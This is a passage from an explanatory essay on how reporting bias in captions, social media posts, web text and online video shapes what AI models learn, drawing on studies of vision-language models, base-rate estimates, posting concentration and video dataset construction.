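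Asking people for the missing information worked much better. The researchers had crowdworkers caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. Under the instructions from COCO, an older caption dataset, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% said something about time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, 52% contained a negation and 44% said something about time. A 50-word minimum alone roughly doubled the mentions of position and number but produced no negations and nothing about time.

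There is less evidence that such captions improve a model. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set, so they trained an existing model, LLaVA-1.5, further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after further training on the same amount of its usual data. Captions written by another AI model cannot easily replace human ones. GPT-4, which wrote much of LLaVA's original training data, often confused left and right.

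### When scale helps

Liu and colleagues found that scale largely overcame reporting bias about color, while Kamath and colleagues claim in their paper's title that scale can't overcome it. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the second is much narrower than the title. The scaling experiment covers only OpenCLIP, and other models in the same paper did far better. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, got 98.3% on position. A model that small can't owe its score to size alone, but neither its developers nor OpenAI published enough about their training data to show what made the difference. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

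Some kinds of information are also harder to generalize from one example to another. Kamath and colleagues point out that the black of "black shoes" looks much like the black of "a black horse", so a model can learn the color from one and apply it to the other. It is harder to learn "before" this way, because "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

This suggests that a model can infer an unstated fact when other text implies it, and that larger models are better at combining such scattered hints. On this explanation, scale doesn't help if the information is absent or if each example gives no information about the others. The results for color fit this well, as do those for counting, which was the least rare of the four kinds of information in LAION and improved most with scale.

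Position fits this pattern less well. OpenCLIP barely beat guessing on it, even though "left of" should carry over from one pair of objects to another about as well as "black" does, since a cup to the left of a plate looks a lot like a chair to the left of a table. The training method is probably the reason. Recognizing the main objects is usually enough to match a photo with its caption, so training does little to make the model use the words "left of" even when they are there. The same is true of a larger model trained in the same way.

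Molmo's score on time is also puzzling. Its training text contained hardly more information about time than LAION's captions (0.3% against 0.2%), but Molmo scored 80.5% and OpenCLIP scored 59%. The most plausible reason is that Molmo was built on a language model, which had already learned the usual order of events from ordinary prose. If so, the explanation holds as long as it covers everything a model has learned from, not only the captions. None of these studies tested this explanation directly by removing the sentences that imply a fact, retraining the model and checking whether it still gets the fact right.

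More accurate models aren't always less biased. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examines a different bias, a tendency to favor popular answers in multiple-choice questions. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate but favored popular answers no less strongly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed the tendency. It was weaker, but still present, in models trained to reason step by step.

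### From typical colors to real frequencies

Knowing that bananas are usually yellow only requires picking the most common of a few options. A base rate, however, is a number, and ordinary prose rarely implies one. Thousands of passages suggest that some teenagers try marijuana and many don't, but few of them help determine whether the share among 16-year-olds is 10% or 30%.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent test of such numbers in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*. They used ten sets of American statistics on topics such as health, drug use, household spending and arrests, and questioned models in two ways. In the first, they asked, for example, whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and treated the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its estimate of the share of 16-year-olds who have. In the second, they asked the model for the probability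 directly. A score of 0 meant the model did no better than an uninformed guess, such as giving every answer equal odds, and 100 meant its figures were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones.

| | Best open model, yes-or-no style question | Best open model, asked for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies by one characteristic, such as age | 22 | 41 |
| Frequencies by two to five characteristics | 17 | 33 |

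OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both since superseded, did better than the open models on a selection of the harder questions, but still did poorly. Giving the national average for everyone, whatever their age or sex, would have scored 46 on those questions. Plečko and colleagues note that every model they tested would score close to zero if measured against that baseline. Letting GPT-4.1 search the web made no difference on the 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

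Low scores here don't prove reporting bias, because the researchers did not check whether the errors lean toward what people write about most. A model could also do badly because it doesn't know how a habit varies with age, income and education. Some of the best results were for arrests, occupations and college degrees, where government websites publish the tables the questions came from. That would fit the idea that models learn what text states or implies, but the researchers looked for signs of memorization and found none.

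As with colors, scores depended heavily on the form of the question, and they nearly doubled when it was about the probability instead of a yes or no. Part of the reason is that the yes-or-no version penalizes a model for choosing the most likely answer. If 20% of 16-year-olds have tried marijuana, "no" is the best guess about any one of them, but a model that is certain of "no" gets the share wrong. The same problem arises when researchers have a model play a thousand people and count the answers. Each answer may be a reasonable guess about one person, but the total badly understates how many people do the less common thing.

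## Whose lives, and which parts of them, appear on social media?

Social media includes some of what news and books leave out, because people who post there often write about their own meals, jobs and moods. But most users post little or nothing, the few who post a lot differ from the rest, and people who post choose what to show.

### Who posts

Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of American adults whether they used Twitter (now X) and, if so, for permission to look at their accounts. In 2019 it reported that the most active 10% of these users wrote 80% of the group's tweets. Only 22% of American adults used Twitter at the time, so about 2% of American adults wrote 80% of the tweets posted by American adults. A follow-up, *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021), found that the most active quarter of users wrote 97% of the tweets over three months.

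TikTok, which a third of American adults use, is much the same. Pew Research Center (2024) found that the top quarter of adult users by posting volume made 98% of all public videos from adult users. Only about half of users post anything, according to Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024).

Such concentration reduces the number of people that a collection of posts effectively represents. Suppose 100 users write 100 tweets. Ten users write eight each, and the other 90 share the remaining 20, an average of 0.22 each. Statisticians calculate the effective size of a sample in which some people count more than others by dividing the square of the total by the sum of the squared individual counts. Here that gives 100² / (10 × 8² + 90 × 0.22²), or about 16. If each user's opinions stay the same from tweet to tweet, the collection provides about as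 much information about the average user as one tweet each from 16 people would.

That calculation also assumes that heavy posters are otherwise like everyone else, which is untrue at least when it comes to politics. In another Pew analysis, reported by Courthouse News, 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a review by Oswald and colleagues, reports that across platforms, periods and cultures, a small minority writes most of the political content and most users only read it.

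The people who opt into political arguments also tend to be ruder. Kellogg Insight's *How Trolls Poison Political Discussions for Everyone Else* (2024) describes research by Mamakos and Finkel on people who comment on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums. Those who commented in partisan forums were the most uncivil, whatever they were discussing. Some of the hostility in political threads therefore comes from who takes part, so it is not good evidence of how people in general talk about politics.

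### Mistaking comments for people

Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that a small number of extreme accounts post so much that other users mistake their behavior for the norm. Their article is a review and relies on measurements by others. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, tested the claim about perception in three surveys of 1,090 Americans. On average, people guessed that 43% of Reddit users had posted a severely toxic comment, but platform data covering 18 months showed that 3.1% had. They also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, while the measured figure was 8.5%.

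The 3.1% figure uses a strict definition, counting only accounts with at least one comment that a Google classifier predicts nine out of ten readers would find hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. If the threshold is five out of ten, the share rises to 33.1%, not far below what people guessed. But the participants had read the strict definition, and when Lee and colleagues showed one group 20 sample comments, that group was good at identifying the ones that met it. So most participants did overestimate how many people behave this way, though saying "only 3% of users are toxic" makes Reddit sound better than it is.

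The 3.1% of accounts that wrote at least one toxic comment produced a third of all comments on Reddit, but that third includes their harmless comments as well as their toxic ones. They wrote over 559 million comments, or nearly 600 each. These figures imply an average of about 37 for everyone else. Someone who writes 600 comments has many more chances to write a toxic one, so a definition that requires only one will pick out prolific accounts even if their comments are no more likely to be toxic.

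In the first survey, participants estimated that toxic accounts wrote 38% of Reddit's content, close to the true figure of 33%. But they wrongly assumed that about 38% of accounts wrote it. A model trained on the comments without data on which account wrote each one is in a worse position, because it cannot distinguish 600 people from one person who commented 600 times.

### Pages that no person wrote

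Language models write a growing share of web text, and that text records nobody's life. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* both estimate this share for the Common Crawl archive. Dolezal and colleagues looked at newly published websites instead, and their abstract appears in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). The company Graphite looked at new articles, and Axios reports its results in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

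| Source | What it covers | Period | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages of any age and language, with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
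| Graphite | New English-language articles, counting only those written mainly by AI | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which includes decades of older writing. The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, since both figures describe pages of any age in the same archive, one month apart. Language can't be the reason, because English pages contain more AI text than others, so an English-only sample should have produced the higher figure. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that one detector flags, while *The uneven rise* adjusts for the AI text that detectors miss and leaves out pages with little text. The 35% for dated pages is also uncertain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet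 Is Written With AI?* warns that they are not a random subset.

AI text is most common on the sites where ordinary people would otherwise describe their own work. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* sorts sites by how many well-connected sites link to them, and estimates that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected. The least connected sites belong to small businesses, local organizations and individuals. Examples from the two least connected groups include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

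All these estimates except Graphite's also count text that AI only edited. If the dog walker asks a chatbot to tidy her account of a bad afternoon, the page still records the afternoon. The share of pages with no human experience behind the AI's words is therefore smaller than 24%, but none of these studies measures how much smaller. Editing can also change the tone of an account. Dolezal and colleagues found evidence that as AI text spreads, online writing becomes more positive and less varied in meaning.

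These figures describe the open web more than social media itself, because Common Crawl captures few pages that require a login.

### Which experiences people bother to report

Even people who post regularly leave out most of what happens to them. Product reviews are useful for studying which experiences people report, because researchers can ask other people to rate the same product and compare the results.

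*Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) examined Amazon's ratings of books, DVDs and videos in 2005. Over half were five stars, and one star was more common than two, three or four. A three-star average therefore usually meant that some people loved the product and others hated it, though the average makes it look mediocre. Hu and colleagues proposed two kinds of selection to explain the pattern: people mostly buy what they expect to like, which raises the ratings, and buyers with strong opinions are more likely to write a review, which leaves fewer ratings in the middle.

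To test this, they gave a music CD to 66 students and asked them all to rate it. About 10% of the 60 who did gave it one or five stars, compared with over 60% of the CD's reviewers on Amazon. The average rating was 3.12 among the students and 3.54 on Amazon.

The students received the CD from a researcher instead of choosing to buy it, so the experiment mixes selection in who buys with selection in who writes a review. Most of the difference is in the five-star ratings, which 3% of the students and almost half of the Amazon reviewers gave, and buyers may have liked the music more. Buyers should also be less likely than the students to hate the CD, yet 17% of the reviewers gave it one star, compared with 7% of the students. That fits the idea that angry buyers are more likely to write reviews, but the 7% is only four of the 60 students.

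Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) provide much stronger evidence from a study of more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms, summarized in Columbia Business School's *Why Online Reviews Are Mainly Positive*. In one of their experiments, some students reviewed the last restaurant they had visited, while others reviewed one they had already reviewed or would be most likely to review. The second group gave far more one-star and five-star ratings. Both groups had chosen their restaurants, so this difference could only come from which visits people think are worth reporting.

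Reviews on the site Yelp also overrepresent extreme experiences. Schoenmueller and colleagues compared frequent and infrequent reviewers of the same restaurants and found that infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 56.5% of the time, compared with 36.1% for frequent reviewers. People who review nearly everywhere they eat have to include unremarkable meals, which lowers their share of extreme ratings.

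This also explains why some platforms have little of the distortion. On the beer site RateBeer and the film site MovieLens, where people tend to rate many products, under 30% of ratings are at the extremes. When people record almost everything, how they felt hardly affects whether they record something, so the ratings give a fair picture of the group that made them, but few people record their marriages or working days so completely.

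The distortion can remove most of the information useful to a system that learns preferences. Schoenmueller and colleagues asked people to rate 39 songs. Those people's average ratings accounted for 17% of the variation in the songs' Amazon sales rank, after allowing for release date, while the average ratings in Amazon reviews accounted for less than 1%. If nearly everyone who reviews a song loves it, its average rating will be high whether it is a hit or few people like it.

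### Performing for everyone at once

Reviewers mainly need a reason to write. Someone who posts about her own life also has to consider what readers will think of her, so self-presentation affects what she posts.

The sociologist Erving Goffman described this in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), which compares people in company to actors on a stage. They perform in a front region, where the audience can see them, and relax in a back region, where it can't. A waiter may be courteous in the dining room and swear in the kitchen. Goffman thought such performances could be honest, since the courtesy may be as real as the swearing. But they depend on keeping audiences apart. The nurse from the opening example talks differently to her patients, her son and her friends.

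Social media merges audiences that are usually separate. Marwick and boyd (2011), who studied how Twitter users imagine their readers, call this context collapse. A nurse's post might reach her manager, her mother and her son's teacher. She can write only what suits all of them, or move the rest to a private group chat. Either way, quarrels at home and complaints about patients stay out of the public record, even if she talks about them every day.

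*Inside the Funhouse Mirror* (Van Bavel, 2026) describes political posts as far more extreme than what most people privately believe. This can still fit with the expectation that merged audiences make people's posts more cautious. A cautious person may tone down a political post or decide not to write it, which leaves more of the conversation to people who are less worried about offending their relatives.

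### Checking posts against life

To measure how far self-presentation distorts a record, a researcher needs some independent knowledge of the person. Online dating profiles are unusually well suited to this because some of what they state can be measured. Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008), in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, invited 80 online daters to a laboratory, measured their height and weight, and checked their ages. About four in five had misstated at least one of the three. Men tended to overstate their height and women to understate their weight, but the errors were mostly small. The daters also rated the accuracy of their own profiles, and their ratings corresponded to the measured errors, so they generally knew when their profiles were inaccurate.

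The prospect of meeting in person limits how much people can exaggerate online. A man who adds an inch to his height may not be caught when he meets a date, but he would be if he added six. This limit is weaker for a travel influencer whose followers will never meet her, and it hardly applies to claims about the private side of a marriage.

Emotions are harder to check. Jordan, Monin and colleagues (2011), in *Misery Has More Company Than People Think*, found that students hid their negative emotions more than their positive ones and underestimated how often their peers had common bad experiences. They made the same mistake about people they knew well, partly because those people suppressed their negative feelings. The study covered everyday life and did not examine social media posts. It shows that even friends, who observe much more of a person's life than a web crawler can collect, get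 an overly cheerful picture.

Researchers can compare posts with feelings more directly through experience sampling, in which they contact people several times a day and ask how they feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) combined four such studies with the participants' Facebook posts. The number of positive and negative words in the posts did not predict how people said they felt, but human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did. A modern language model uses context much as the judges did, so it should also predict mood better than a word count. However, posts provide no evidence about the hours when someone felt too low to post.

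People seem to look less sad on social media than they are, but angrier. Brady, a psychologist, asked Twitter users in real time how outraged they were and had observers judge the same users' tweets. The observers saw more outrage than the users reported. The users may have written more angrily than they felt, or the observers may have misread them. Either way, using the observers' judgments to measure public anger would overstate it.

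### When profiles are accurate

Back, Stopfer and colleagues (2010) tested the common belief that social media profiles show idealized versions of their owners. They studied 236 young users of Facebook and similar German sites. They measured each user's actual personality by combining self-ratings with ratings by close friends. The users also described the personality they would like to have. Strangers then looked at the profiles and rated each owner's personality.

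The strangers' impressions matched the actual personalities better than chance, and the ideal selves added essentially nothing to the match. Back and colleagues suggested that this was because profiles included material that owners could not fully control, such as messages from friends, and because those friends would notice a false picture. The strangers did best on extraversion and openness to new experience and worst on neuroticism, the tendency toward anxiety and low mood. The poor result for neuroticism fits the finding by Jordan and colleagues that people hide such feelings, but neuroticism is also hard to judge when meeting a stranger in person, so concealment online may not be the whole reason.

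This is good evidence against the view that profiles are mostly fiction, at least for young people on the sites of that period. It doesn't show that profiles are a fair record of behavior, because judging personality only requires ranking people roughly correctly. Suppose one student goes to a party every week and another goes twice a year, and both post photos of every party and nothing else. The first student's profile will have far more party photos, and a stranger will correctly conclude that she is more outgoing. But someone who used either profile to estimate how students spend their time would conclude that they only go to parties. The comparison between the students is accurate because they have the same posting habits, but those habits make it impossible to estimate from their profiles how often either one studies or sleeps.

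Toma and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. If most men add about an inch to their height, ranking them by stated height will still put them in nearly the right order, but the average will be about an inch too high. A record can therefore help distinguish between people even when it misrepresents what people are typically like.

### Do posts show what people want to be?

Someone who posts only her best dinners gives a poor account of what she eats, but she shows what she considers a good dinner. Curated posts might therefore be better evidence of people's ideals than of their lives, which would matter for a system designed to learn human values.

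Back and colleagues' finding supports using profiles as evidence of what people are like, but it weakens them as evidence of what people want to be like. If ideal selves had strongly shaped the profiles, the strangers' impressions should have reflected them, but they didn't. However, Back and colleagues measured ideals as personality traits, such as wanting to be calmer or more outgoing. A profile could fail to convey that its owner wishes she were calmer and still show that she admires home cooking and well-behaved children.

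It is also unclear whose ideals the posts express. When men in Toma and colleagues' study added an inch to their height, they were responding to what they thought women wanted. Some probably wished they were taller, but their profiles would look the same if they only wanted more replies.

Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where many people privately reject a norm but go along with it because they think everyone else supports it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* applies this idea to machines that learn norms from what people say or do. If many people express support for a norm only because they fear disapproval, a robot that learns from them will follow a norm they would like to abandon.

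*Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* uses a simulation to show how the opinions people express can misrepresent their private ones without anyone intending to deceive. About 70% of the simulated people privately lean toward one side of a question. Each judges public opinion from the views that eight neighbors express, and wants both to be sincere and to avoid looking extreme. Under some conditions, members of the majority come to believe they are in the minority. A dataset of their statements would contain the same mistake, and collecting more statements from them would not correct it.

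Lee and colleagues found that their participants wanted less harmful content online and underestimated how many other Americans wanted the same. Someone who inferred Americans' wishes from what appears in their social media feeds would make a similar error. Telling participants how few accounts post toxic comments reduced the misperception, but it did not make them less cynical or more trusting in general.

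People rarely post about some of their ideals. They may badly want to sleep more, get out of debt or stop drinking, but announcing such a goal reveals a problem. For some of these wishes, a search history is a better source than a profile. Other ideals, such as travel, fitness and tidy kitchens, photograph well. Counting posts would make these look more important than they are, for the same reason that counting news articles makes terrorism look like a leading cause of death.

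Posts are stronger evidence that someone holds an ideal when they express it to different audiences. If a nurse posts a photograph of homemade pasta under her own name and praises home cooking, she may be trying to impress her mother. If she also asks an anonymous forum how to find time to cook after a late shift, that explanation becomes less likely, because nobody there knows who she is. The anonymous question also suggests that her late shifts make it hard to cook, which the photograph doesn't show.

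## What does online video leave out?

Popular online videos are polished and made for an audience, so they seem an even worse guide to daily life than curated posts. They are also a small part of what people upload. When researchers sampled YouTube at random, half the videos had about 40 views or fewer, and many recorded meetings, homework or family events that the uploaders never meant for strangers. Training sets contain few such videos because developers usually find material through search engines and then filter it, and both steps favor popular, well-made videos.

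### Guessing video addresses

YouTube does not offer researchers a random sample of its videos. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues explain in *TubeStats and TokStats* (2026) that most studies start from keyword searches or known channels, which overrepresent popular material. TikTok has a research tool meant to return random videos, but an audit they cite found that over 55% of the videos returned dated from a Saturday.

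Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier in its web address, apparently chosen at random from about 18.4 quintillion possibilities. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found videos by having computers try random identifiers, much as pollsters dial random phone numbers. Finding each video took more than a billion guesses, and collecting about 10,000 took months on a university computing cluster.

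The success rate of the guesses also gives an estimate of how many videos exist. For example, if one in 1.3 billion guesses finds a video, the 18.4 quintillion possible identifiers include about 14 billion videos. In 2025, YouTube announced that it had "over 20 billion uploaded videos". Zuckerman and McGrady's team repeated its estimate the next day and got 19.4 billion, as they report in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (2026). YouTube did not say whether its total included private or deleted videos, which the estimate leaves out, so the comparison is only a rough check on the method.

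The team now uses a faster method that relies on a quirk of YouTube's search engine. If a video's identifier contains a hyphen, searching for the part before the hyphen will find the video. This cuts the work from months to hours, and the results closely match those from fully random guessing.

TikTok's identifiers are less random, because the first half records when the video was posted, to the second. Researchers can therefore pick a second and try tens of thousands of possibilities for the rest. *TubeStats and TokStats* describes using this method to sample TikTok's whole history, though a sample still takes months. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) used a related method to collect more than 99% of the posts from one full hour and from one minute in every hour of a day.

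The main YouTube figures come from samples taken in different years.

| Measure | Year of sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of views | 2024 | 41 |
| Videos with at least 10,000 views | 2022 | just under 4% |
| Videos with more than 1,000 views | 2022 | 13% |
| Videos with no views | 2022 | 4.9% |
| Videos with no comments | 2022 | 72.6% |

According to *What We Discovered on ‘Deep YouTube’*, videos with at least 10,000 views receive nearly 94% of all views. On average, each gets well over 300 times as many views as a video below that threshold. The 94% is less certain than the median because it depends heavily on a few enormous hits. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* reports that 16 videos accounted for more than half of the views in the sample, so a different random sample could have given a noticeably different share, whereas missing those 16 videos would hardly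 have changed the median.

### Videos for a handful of people

Zuckerman and McGrady found classified ads, condo board meetings, homework assignments, family birthdays and messages to friends in their samples. A recording of a board meeting serves its purpose if ten residents who missed the meeting watch it. Some uploads may be accidental. In *Ryan McGrady and Kevin Zheng*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, McGrady describes videos in which someone seems to be fumbling with the buttons on their phone. Many Hindi videos resemble private postcards, and the terms of endearment in their comments suggest that a spouse or relative wrote them.

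The style of the videos also suggests that many uploaders aren't trying to attract a large audience. Germain reports in *How a computer that ‘drunk dials’ videos is exposing YouTube’s secrets* that only 38% of the random videos showed any editing, over half had shaky camera work, and fewer than 4% asked viewers to like the video or subscribe. This is better evidence of what uploaders wanted than view counts are, because a video with 41 views may be a message to a cousin or come from someone who hoped for a million viewers. McGrady says the samples contain both.

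These findings weaken the claim that behavior in uploaded video is mostly a performance for strangers. Much of the polish in the videos people see comes from ranking and search, which select the small share made by people good at attracting viewers. But a small audience can still affect behavior, as when a student filming a homework assignment performs for a teacher.

A random sample of uploads also doesn't represent everyday life. When the researchers classified some of the videos by hand, nearly 30% were about video games and about 3% were religious. People upload special occasions such as birthdays but rarely film an ordinary breakfast. Removing the influence of ranking would make a dataset less polished, but it would not correct for what people choose to film. The samples also exclude private videos, which may show more of family life.

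### Searching for everyday actions

Developers who want videos of a particular action usually search for it. For *Hollywood in Homes*, Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) searched YouTube for everyday actions such as drinking from a cup, reading a book and opening a refrigerator, and got entertaining and often atypical videos. They give examples but don't count the unusual results. They were trying to build a dataset of household life and concluded that search could not supply it.

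Ordinary actions are hard to find in online video, even when the footage exists, because people rarely label them. *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions* (Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues, 2017) points out that people have little reason to label a video "opening a microwave". Someone opens a microwave in the background of many home videos, but their titles mention the birthday or the new kitchen. This reporting bias in the labels is a better explanation than the suggestion that people don't upload boring videos because nobody would watch them. The random samples show that this suggestion is wrong as a general explanation, since people upload billions of videos that almost nobody watches.

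When developers collect videos by searching, the resulting dataset also depends partly on when they ran their searches. Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by Design?*, repeated eleven searches every week for six months through YouTube's interface for programmers and researchers. The number of videos they could retrieve from a given period dropped sharply within 20 to 60 days of publication, although the videos were still on the site. Identical searches also returned different videos at different times.

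Sigurdsson and colleagues paid people to act out short scenes at home. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the name of a room, five random objects and five random actions. Each worker chose two objects and two actions and wrote a realistic scene around them. Other workers then filmed themselves performing it. Nobody accepted the filming task until it paid $3 a video, but bonuses for new and returning workers later brought the base cost down to about $1. The resulting dataset, Charades, contains 9,848 videos by 267 people, averaging 30 seconds each.

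Charades was meant to avoid the bias of entertainment video, and it shows real homes, with the clutter and poor lighting that a laboratory would lack. But the researchers chose its 40 objects and 30 actions from an analysis of 549 film scripts. Choosing generic words probably limited the resulting bias, since people in films also open doors and sit on chairs. However, an activity that screenwriters ignore, such as descaling a kettle, was less likely to be included.

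The design also makes Charades useless for estimating how often people do things. The researchers offered objects and actions at random, which gave rare ones nearly the same chance as common ones. They note that words in the dataset occur with fairly even frequency, whereas the natural world has a long tail of rare events. The videos are also unnaturally busy, with an average of 6.8 labeled actions in 30 seconds, while someone at home may sit on a sofa for an hour and do almost nothing else.

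Sigurdsson and colleagues argue that the order of actions reflects real behavior because the scriptwriters were imagining boring, realistic scenes. In the videos, people who open a window often look out of it next. People may really behave this way, or writers may add the look to give the actor something to do. Telling which would require recordings of people who weren't following a script.

### Looking inside vlogs

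Fouhey and colleagues looked for everyday actions in videos about something else. They chose lifestyle vlogs, in which people present their daily routines, and searched YouTube for phrases such as "daily routine 2013". The searches returned 216,000 videos, about 23% of them relevant. Software then selected promising videos, split them into clips and removed most of the scenes in which people only talked to the camera, and human workers did a final check. The resulting dataset, VLOG, has 114,000 clips from 10,700 uploaders, or just over 14 days of video.

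VLOG, a video dataset collected without searching for each action or object by name, has 296 examples of people using microwaves. HICO, an image dataset whose creators did search for people using microwaves, has 22, and Charades has two. Across 15 kinds of object, VLOG has on average five times as many examples as the largest earlier dataset, although Charades has more examples of people using doors.

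They then tested whether software trained on images that developers had found by searching for labels could make sense of the vlogs.

| Test | Result on the original kind of images (%) | Result on VLOG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scene among the program's top five guesses | 85 | 43 |
| Confident refrigerator detections that were correct | 96 | 44 |

The scene program had learned from 1.8 million images from the Places365 collection, where kitchens tend to have clear counters and bedrooms have neatly made beds. It often misclassified real kitchens in use as laboratories or ice cream parlors. The refrigerator detector made many of its mistakes on shelves. Fouhey and colleagues suspect that its training images contained too few shelf-like objects that were not refrigerators, because the people who collected them were looking for refrigerators and other listed objects.

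Framing explains part of the drop in scene accuracy. The program was right 66.5% of the time when the nearest object was between about 1.2 and 3.7 meters from the camera, but only 28.2% when it was within 45 centimeters. Photos labeled "kitchen" usually show the whole room, while a vlog may show only a hand and a saucepan. The figures don't separate the effect of framing from that of unmade beds and dirty dishes. But framing is also a form of selection, since it reflects what people consider a good picture of a kitchen, just as tidiness does.

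Fouhey and colleagues describe the routines in vlogs as partly aspirational, so a woman who films herself getting up at seven and drinking black coffee may usually get up at nine. They argue that the individual movements are still realistic, because she pours the coffee normally even if she doesn't do it every day. The VLOG dataset is therefore a reasonable source for learning how people handle objects, but a poor one for learning their habits. Beds, for instance, are especially common in the dataset because so many of the videos start in the morning.

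### What the filters remove

Miech, Zhukov and colleagues used both search and popularity filters to build HowTo100M, a dataset of narrated instructional videos released in 2019. They took about 23,000 tasks from the advice site WikiHow and searched YouTube for each one, adding "how to" in front. From the first 200 results of each search, they kept only videos with English subtitles, including automatic or translated ones. They also removed videos with fewer than 100 views, which they said were often amateurish or of poor quality. About 1.2 million videos remained.

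In the random samples, the median video has 41 views, and *TubeStats and TokStats* puts a video with 150 views at the 68th percentile, so a minimum of 100 views would remove more than half of YouTube. The minimum probably removed a much smaller share of the search results, because the search engine had already favored popular videos. The subtitle requirement may matter as much, since Zuckerman and McGrady report that more than half of the videos on YouTube have no caption data. A video of someone washing dishes without explaining what she is doing is unlikely to meet that requirement.

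The list of tasks also leaves out most of what people do without thinking, because guides are useful mainly for things people don't already know how to do. Miech and colleagues wanted to link spoken words to visible actions, so they reasonably dropped WikiHow's categories on relationships and on finance and business as well. A model trained on the resulting videos would have many examples of physical tasks such as furniture repair, but few of people trying to resolve a problem with a friend.

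These choices carry over to later models. The video model V-JEPA 2, for example, learned partly from HowTo100M's tutorials. Quality filters can have a similar effect when developers start with a broader pool of video. Shaky camera work is common in the random samples, so tests for visual appeal, such as NVIDIA's, are likely to remove many of the unpolished videos that remain after the search stage.

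Zuckerman and McGrady describe an older quality filter at a state photo lab in Hungary. Customers could ask for all their pictures or "only the good ones", and technicians set the flawed ones aside. Researchers later rescued some of the rejects from the trash, and about 100,000 from 1985 to 1988 still exist on uncut rolls. The pictures show people in patterned aprons, bedrooms with bright curtains, and a wall covered by a photo of a waterfall.

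Zuckerman and McGrady think this picture of ordinary life would be hard to match with a deliberately assembled archive. They don't compare the rejected prints with the good ones, which may have shown the same bedrooms. The technicians judged focus and color rather than subject, so unlike a filter that favors motion, theirs may have had little effect on which activities appeared.

### Cuts, successes and spectacular failures

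Editing removes parts of an action even from videos that do get posted. Pasta water can take ten minutes to boil, but a cooking video may cut from a cold pot to a bubbling one. If the cook drops an egg or needs three attempts to flip an omelet, she can cut the mistakes. Fouhey and colleagues found that many vlogs were trimmed so tightly that their software had to locate cuts very precisely to separate the clips. Sigurdsson and colleagues report that ActivityNet, another dataset of YouTube videos, also contains a lot of professional editing.

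Dataset developers often split videos at the cuts, which prevents a model from treating two separate shots as one continuous movement. But if a cooking video cuts from a cold pot to a boiling one, the two shots end up in different clips, and neither shows how long the water took to boil. Narration can restore some of this information, since a cook may say that the water takes ten minutes, but she is less likely to mention failed attempts, such as omelets she threw away.

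"Fail" compilations have the opposite bias from demonstration videos because they select for failure. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2020), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, collected more than 20,000 clips from such compilations on YouTube and had people mark the moment when each action stopped going as intended. The clips are useful for training a program to recognize that moment, which successful demonstrations can't show, but they are less useful as a sample of how people fail. A failure appears in a compilation only if someone films it, it is obvious within a few seconds, and it is funny or alarming enough to share, as when a skateboarder hits a railing.

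Combining tutorials with fail compilations doesn't produce a realistic success rate. Suppose people manage to flip an omelet on 40% of their attempts. Tutorials show only successes and fail compilations show only failures, so a dataset with 900 tutorial clips and 100 fail clips would have a success rate of 90%. With 500 of each, the rate would be 50%. These rates depend only on how many clips the developer took from each source, and they would be the same if people succeeded on 4% of their attempts. The missing failures also matter for a system that infers what people value, because its data leaves out what they tried and gave up on.

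Online video leaves out many ordinary failures because they are too dull for a compilation of fails and too untidy for a tutorial. People read the same paragraph four times, put a fitted sheet on the wrong way round, or serve a lumpy sauce because dinner is already late. The sauce is also hard to classify, since the cook made it badly but still fed her family. Other failures take too long to fit in a clip. Someone who quits the guitar after a month may upload two early practice videos and then nothing, and viewers can't tell whether they quit or kept playing without filming.

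The hardest failures to film are failures to act. If a woman forgets to take the trash out, a camera in her kitchen shows only that she went to bed. A viewer would need to know that it was collection night and that she had meant to take the trash out. Mistakes that nobody notices until later, such as paying the wrong bill, look like successes at the time.

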